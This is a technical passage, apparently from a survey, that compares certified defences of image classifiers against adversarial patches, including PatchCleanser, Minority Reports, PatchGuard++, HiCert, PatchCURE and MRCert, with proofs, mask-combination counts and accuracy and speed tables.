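The proof uses the same condition as double-masking, that the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Let $m^*$ be a mask that hides the whole patch, and let $y$ be the correct label. Whenever $m^*$ is in a contest, the patch is hidden and the network outputs $y$. The opposing mask has a different label, so it is eliminated, whichever of the two was the challenger. The mask $m^*$ is therefore never eliminated, and the only label left must be $y$. Because the condition is the same, challenger masking has the same certified robust accuracy as double-masking.

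Each contest takes one forward pass and removes one mask. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ masks there can be at most $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ contests, so the total is at most

$$|\mathcal{M}| + (|\mathcal{M}| - 1) = 2|\mathcal{M}| - 1$$

For PatchCleanser's 36 masks, that is 71 passes, compared with 1,296 for double-masking, or 666 with stored predictions.

The table compares the rules for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image. In the middle column, one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, while all the others give the same wrong label.

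| Rule | All predictions agree | Typical successful attack on the network | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-masking, 36 masks | 36 | 72 | 1,296 |
| Challenger masking, 36 masks | 36 | 71 | 71 |
| CertMask, $k=1$, 196 masks | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| CertMask, $k=6$, 1,176 masks | 1,176 | 1,176 | 1,176 |

Against a typical attack, challenger masking saves almost no computation, because the mask with the correct label has to eliminate all 35 others. It helps more on a clean image where one mask gives a wrong label. If that mask loses its first contest, the system needs only 37 passes, while double-masking needs 72. As expected, Xiang and colleagues measured shorter running times with challenger masking on clean ImageNet images.

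Xiang and colleagues also measured slightly lower clean accuracy with challenger masking. Double-masking accepts a minority label only if every second mask leaves it unchanged. In challenger masking, no single mask has to pass that test. Several masks with the same wrong label can together eliminate the correct ones, and the current winner survives even when the second mask produces a third label. A wrong minority label therefore wins more often on images that the system can't certify. They prioritised accuracy and made double-masking the default.

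Challenger masking is also harder to run in parallel, because each contest depends on the result of the one before. Double-masking can run all 36 passes of its second round at the same time. With 36 graphics cards, it could deal with a typical attack in the time of two passes, whereas challenger masking would need up to 36 passes in succession.

The advantage of challenger masking over double-masking grows with the number of masks. A 448-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch needs 169 masks at the default spacing, so double-masking takes up to 28,561 passes and challenger masking up to 337. Against two patches on a 224-pixel image, the first round has 666 combinations of masks, and the worst cases are 443,556 and 1,331 passes. An operator who expects attackers to try to slow the system down could reasonably accept a small loss of clean accuracy in exchange for the lower worst case. Certification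 is no faster, however, because it still has to check every pair of masks, or every set of four when there are two patches.

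## What weaker and stronger guarantees cost

PatchCleanser guarantees recovery, which means it returns the right label whatever the patch contains. Certifying an image for recovery requires correct predictions under every pair of masks. Detection is a weaker guarantee that lets the system raise an alarm instead of giving a label, and it requires only single masks. Some users also want a certificate with each answer, even if the image already has a patch on it when it arrives, and this requires combinations of up to four masks.

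The table counts the different combinations for three sizes of mask set.

| Guarantee | Masks combined | Set of 6 masks | Set of 12 masks | Set of 36 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Recovery | up to 2 | 21 | 78 | 666 |
| Certificate in use, unpatched image | up to 3 | 41 | 298 | 7,806 |
| Certificate in use, patched image | up to 4 | 56 | 793 | 66,711 |

### Raising an alarm when predictions disagree

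McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, described a detector that needs only one round of masks. In the simplified form that later papers use, the system runs the network once for each mask in a covering mask set. If all the one-mask predictions agree, it returns their label. Any disagreement raises an alarm. For a certified image $x$ with correct label $y$, the guarantee is

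$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{A}(x): \; M(x') \in \{\, y, \text{alarm} \,\}$$

The proof requires the network to label the clean image correctly under each individual mask. Whatever patch the attacker adds, some mask $m^*$ hides all of it, so the prediction under $m^*$ is still $y$. The system returns $y$ if all the other predictions match and raises an alarm if any of them differs. One round is enough because the system doesn't have to work out which of the conflicting predictions is right.

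The original version used many more masks. To protect CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches, McCoyd and colleagues slid a 7 by 7 mask over the image one pixel at a time, which takes 26 × 26 = 676 passes. Nine neighbouring masks completely hide any patch. The basic system raised an alarm only if two different labels each filled a 3 by 3 cluster of predictions, so an isolated wrong prediction on a clean image did not trigger one. The full version averaged the network's confidence over each cluster and compared it with a threshold. A low threshold gave 78.8% clean accuracy and 77.6% certified accuracy, while a high one gave 92.4% and 43.8%.

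On a 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch, one-pixel steps would take 191² = 36,481 passes. Xiang and colleagues, who proposed a faster detector called PatchGuard++ in 2021, therefore called Minority Reports computationally infeasible on ImageNet. But Minority Reports had already suggested longer steps for larger images. With 16-pixel steps, its rule gives squares 80 pixels wide and 100 passes. The simplified version doesn't need clusters, so it can use PatchCleanser's 36 masks.

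### False alarms and forced alarms

A patch that makes the network mislabel a certified image always triggers the alarm, because the prediction under $m^*$ stays correct. An attacker can therefore still stop the detector from giving any label, even though they can't make it give a wrong one. This is easier than making the network mislabel the image, since the attacker only needs to change the prediction under one of the 36 masks.

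How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a face-recognition checkpoint, where someone wearing a patch gets a closer inspection, so forcing an alarm gains the attacker little. Xiang and colleagues point to fully driverless cars, which have no person to take over. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* also criticises certified detection for using its fallback too often. *CrossCert* (2024) compares the outputs of two recovery defences and, for some images, also guarantees that the system will return the right label without an alarm.

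Detectors also raise alarms on clean images. Under the simplified rule, the system labels a clean image correctly only if every one-mask prediction is correct. Certification requires the same condition, so clean and certified accuracy are equal. With the ViT from the original PatchCleanser tests and a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, both are 74.3%. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images with that network and had a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Switching to detection raises certified accuracy by about 12 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by almost 10.

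### How fast detectors run

The next table compares detectors with similar recovery defences on ImageNet, using the PatchCURE benchmark and the same patch size. For the detectors, the accuracy is both clean and certified.

| Detector | Accuracy | Images per second | Related recovery defence | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports, ViT | 74.3% | 2.5 | PatchCleanser | 61.1% | 2.1 |
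| ViP | 74.6% | 2.5 | ViP, robust | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2, $k=12$ | 64.7% | 196.8 | same network | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 14x1, $k=12$ | 63.5% | 192.3 | same network | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, 2x2, $k=12$ | 59.5% | 166.5 | same network | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchGuard++ | 49.8% | 151.1 | PatchGuard, BagNet-33 | 24.0% | 183.4 |

Minority Reports runs 77 times slower than an undefended ViT-B and is hardly faster than PatchCleanser. Both run the whole first round on every clean image, and that round accounts for more than half of PatchCleanser's work. Leaving out the second round should still have saved more than it did. PatchCleanser averaged about 68 passes per clean image, so a detector with 36 passes should handle about four images per second instead of the measured 2.5. Xiang and colleagues don't list the detector's mask count or explain its speed.

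Detection needs less computation than PatchCleanser in the worst case because it never takes more than one round. The system can also stop as soon as two predictions differ, so an attack shortens its computation but lengthens PatchCleanser's.

PatchCURE can apply its masks after the network's last layer, so detection needs almost no extra computation. With 14x2 token groups, it certifies detection for 64.7% of images at the speed of an undefended network. PatchCleanser certifies fewer images for recovery, with 91 times the computation. However, PatchCURE's network labels 79.4% of clean images correctly without a defence, so the detector withholds or changes a correct label on at least 14.7% of clean images.

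Of the three token groupings, 14x1 certifies the most images for recovery, and 14x2 certifies the most for detection. One 14x2 mask hides 29% of the image, and the network can often still classify it correctly, but two masks can hide 57%.

A system could screen images with a fast detector, returning the detector's label when there is no alarm and running PatchCleanser, a slower recovery defence, when there is one. But up to 35% of clean images would still need PatchCleanser, so the average overhead could be as high as 1 + 0.35 × 91, or about 33. An attacker could also force the system to run PatchCleanser every time.

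### Using confidence to adjust the alarm

Xiang and colleagues built PatchGuard++ on BagNet, which limits each feature to a small part of the image. The system extracts the features once and slides a mask over them. With 33-pixel receptive fields and a 32-pixel patch, the mask covers 8 by 8 features and has 17² = 289 positions. Each masked prediction needs only an average and a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard++ came within about one percentage point of Minority Reports with a hundredth of the computation.

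PatchGuard++ ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. This prevents some false alarms, but an image can then be certified only if every masked prediction on the clean image is correct and confident. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.8 gave 62.9% clean accuracy and 28.0% certified accuracy. At 0.5 the figures were 60.9% and 39.0%, and at 0.3 they were 56.1% and 45.4%. The benchmark's figure of 49.8% for both clean and certified accuracy fits this pattern if its threshold was zero.

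HiCert, Zhou and colleagues' detector, uses low confidence in the opposite way. It raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the label of the whole image or has low confidence. An image can therefore pass certification even if some masked predictions are wrong, as long as the wrong ones have low confidence. If a patch makes the network mislabel the whole image, the prediction under $m^*$ is either correct, and so differs from the whole-image label, or wrong with low confidence, and either case triggers the alarm.

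On ImageNet, this reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from ViP's 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. The 9.1 points match the difference between an undefended ViT-B's 83.7% and ViP's 74.6%, so the clean accuracy here apparently includes correct labels that come with an alarm. The share of images certified is a poor measure of such a detector on its own because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a system that raised an alarm on every image would certify all of them.

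### Why the usual certificate fails on a patched image

Certified robust accuracy describes a test set. A user may instead want to know whether a patch could have changed the answer for the image in front of the camera. The correct label is unknown at that point, so the certification check has to use the network's own label. For an incoming image $\hat{x}$, the masking condition becomes

$$F(\hat{x} \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = F(\hat{x}) \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

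Zhou and colleagues prove in their work on MRCert that if a patch changes the network's label for a certified image, the patched image always fails this check. Let $x$ be the clean image and $x'$ the patched one, with $F(x') \ne F(x)$. Some mask $m^*$ hides the patch, so $x' \odot m^* = x \odot m^*$. Because $x$ passed the check, the network labels $x \odot m^*$ as $F(x)$. It therefore gives $x' \odot m^*$ the same label, which differs from $F(x')$, so $x'$ fails.

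PatchCleanser would still return the right label for $x'$, but without a certificate. Comparing the masked predictions with the recovered label instead of $F(x')$ would rarely help, because most masks leave the patch in place, and the classifier usually mislabels those images.

A certificate for a patched image $x'$ has to cover every image that differs from $x'$ by one patch. These include the clean image $x$, so the certificate would guarantee that the answer is the same as without the patch. But they also include images with a second patch elsewhere, so certifying a patched image is about as demanding as recovering from two patches, which takes combinations of four masks.

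Voting defences can issue such certificates without extra passes, but the winning label needs a very large lead. A patch that can overlap $\Delta$ strips can reduce the lead by $2\Delta$, and the remaining lead must still exceed $2\Delta$, so the clean image needs a lead of more than $4\Delta$. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, that is a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224.

### How MRCert chooses and certifies a label

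MRCert extends masking to images that may already carry a patch. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If the predictions under all pairs of masks match the label of the whole image, the system returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that prediction.
3. If there is no such mask, it looks for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added.
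4. If that fails too, it returns the label of the whole image.

PatchCleanser adds only one more mask in its second round. That would be unsafe here because the image may have two patches. The first mask could miss both and the second could hide only one, so the other patch could keep the predicted label wrong.

To certify a label from step 1, the system also checks that adding a third mask never changes it. To certify one from step 2, it needs a mask $m_1$ whose prediction, say "dog", stays the same under any three further masks. Suppose an incoming image meets this condition and another image differs from it by one patch. Some mask $m_2$ hides the difference, so the two images are identical once $m_1$ and $m_2$ are applied. The network therefore predicts "dog" for both masked images, even with any two more masks added.

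On the other image, none of the first three steps can return a label other than "dog", because each tests combinations that include $m_1$ and $m_2$. If the system reaches step 3, that step must succeed, since $m_1$ and $m_2$ pass its test. MRCert therefore returns "dog" for every such image, including the clean one. As with voting, a certified answer may still be wrong. The guarantee also applies only if the incoming image has at most one patch.

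### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

With 36 masks on the input image, MRCert would have to check the same 66,711 combinations as PatchCleanser for two patches, which takes at least several minutes per image. Zhou and colleagues instead used PatchCURE's ViT-B with 14x1 token groups, split after the sixth of its 12 layers. The first six layers run once per image, and only the last six run for each combination. They don't state the number of masks, but PatchCURE's default rule gives 12 for a 32-pixel patch and 13 for a 16-pixel one. Twelve masks form 793 combinations. Because neighbouring masks overlap, only 438 combinations hide different sets of columns, so a system that skipped the duplicates could avoid almost half the work.

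PatchCURE's 14x2 grouping needs only six masks and 56 combinations, but four of those masks together can hide all seven groups of tokens, leaving the network nothing to classify. With 14x1 groups and a 32-pixel patch, four masks leave at least two of the 14 columns visible.

### What MRCert certifies

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. They optimised each patch against the undefended network from 80 random starts, with 150 steps per start, and kept the most damaging result. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 14.6%. Of the images the network misclassified under attack, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. Across all 500 images, PatchCURE was slightly more accurate, at 67.6% compared with MRCert's 62.4%.

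With 32-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on every image. MRCert then certified 24.8% of the images and had an accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE. These attacks did not target MRCert's own rules, so a stronger attacker might prevent more certificates.

The results on clean images give lower bounds that hold against any attack. The table's last column is the share of images for which the system would return both the right label and a certificate for every possible patched version. VOT is the voting defence from *CrossCert*, with 19-pixel strips.

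| Defence | Patch width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Certified even when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | none |
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | none |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| VOT | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

MRCert keeps nearly all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy, but certifies 13.9 percentage points fewer clean images with a 32-pixel patch. Its condition requires correct predictions under three masks, which can hide 64% of the image, compared with 43% for the two masks PatchCURE uses. Certifying patched images takes four masks, which can hide 86% of the image for a 32-pixel patch and 57% for a 16-pixel one. This probably explains why the figures in the last column fall so sharply for the larger patch. On ImageNette, an easier dataset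 with ten classes, MRCert still reached 66.7% in that column with 32-pixel patches.

### The time a certificate takes

MRCert took 34 hours on the ImageNet validation set with one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues cite slightly longer times for PatchCleanser and for CrossCert, which took 41 hours. MRCert gives a stronger guarantee without lengthening certification because its network repeats only half its layers and uses fewer masks.

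Zhou and colleagues do not report the time per image in use, but the number of combinations gives a rough estimate. Each combination requires running half the network again. Confirming a label in step 1 takes 78 combinations, or about as much computation as 40 undefended passes. Certifying that label takes up to 298 combinations, or about 150 passes, and certifying a patched image takes up to 793, or about 400 passes. With the same network, PatchCURE needs the equivalent of about 12 undefended passes to recover a label without a certificate.

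The estimate fits the measured time. If 400 passes take 2.4 seconds, each takes 6 milliseconds, close to the 5.2 milliseconds an undefended ViT-B took on a different GPU in the PatchCURE benchmark. A user could therefore wait about two seconds for a certificate on a patched image.

Placing the masks after the last layer could reduce this wait. With PatchCURE's 2x2 grouping, four masks hide at most 16 of the 49 token groups, although Zhou and colleagues ruled the grouping out because they expected the masks to hide every group. Xiang and colleagues had already used it, with masks after the last layer, to certify 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches. MRCert reached 15.6% under the same condition, which it uses to certify every patched version of an image. Each of the 66,711 mask combinations would repeat only the final average and classifier, so together they would need about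 as much arithmetic as three or four undefended passes. Clean accuracy would be lower, since it was 72.0% in Xiang and colleagues' test, compared with 81.3% for MRCert.
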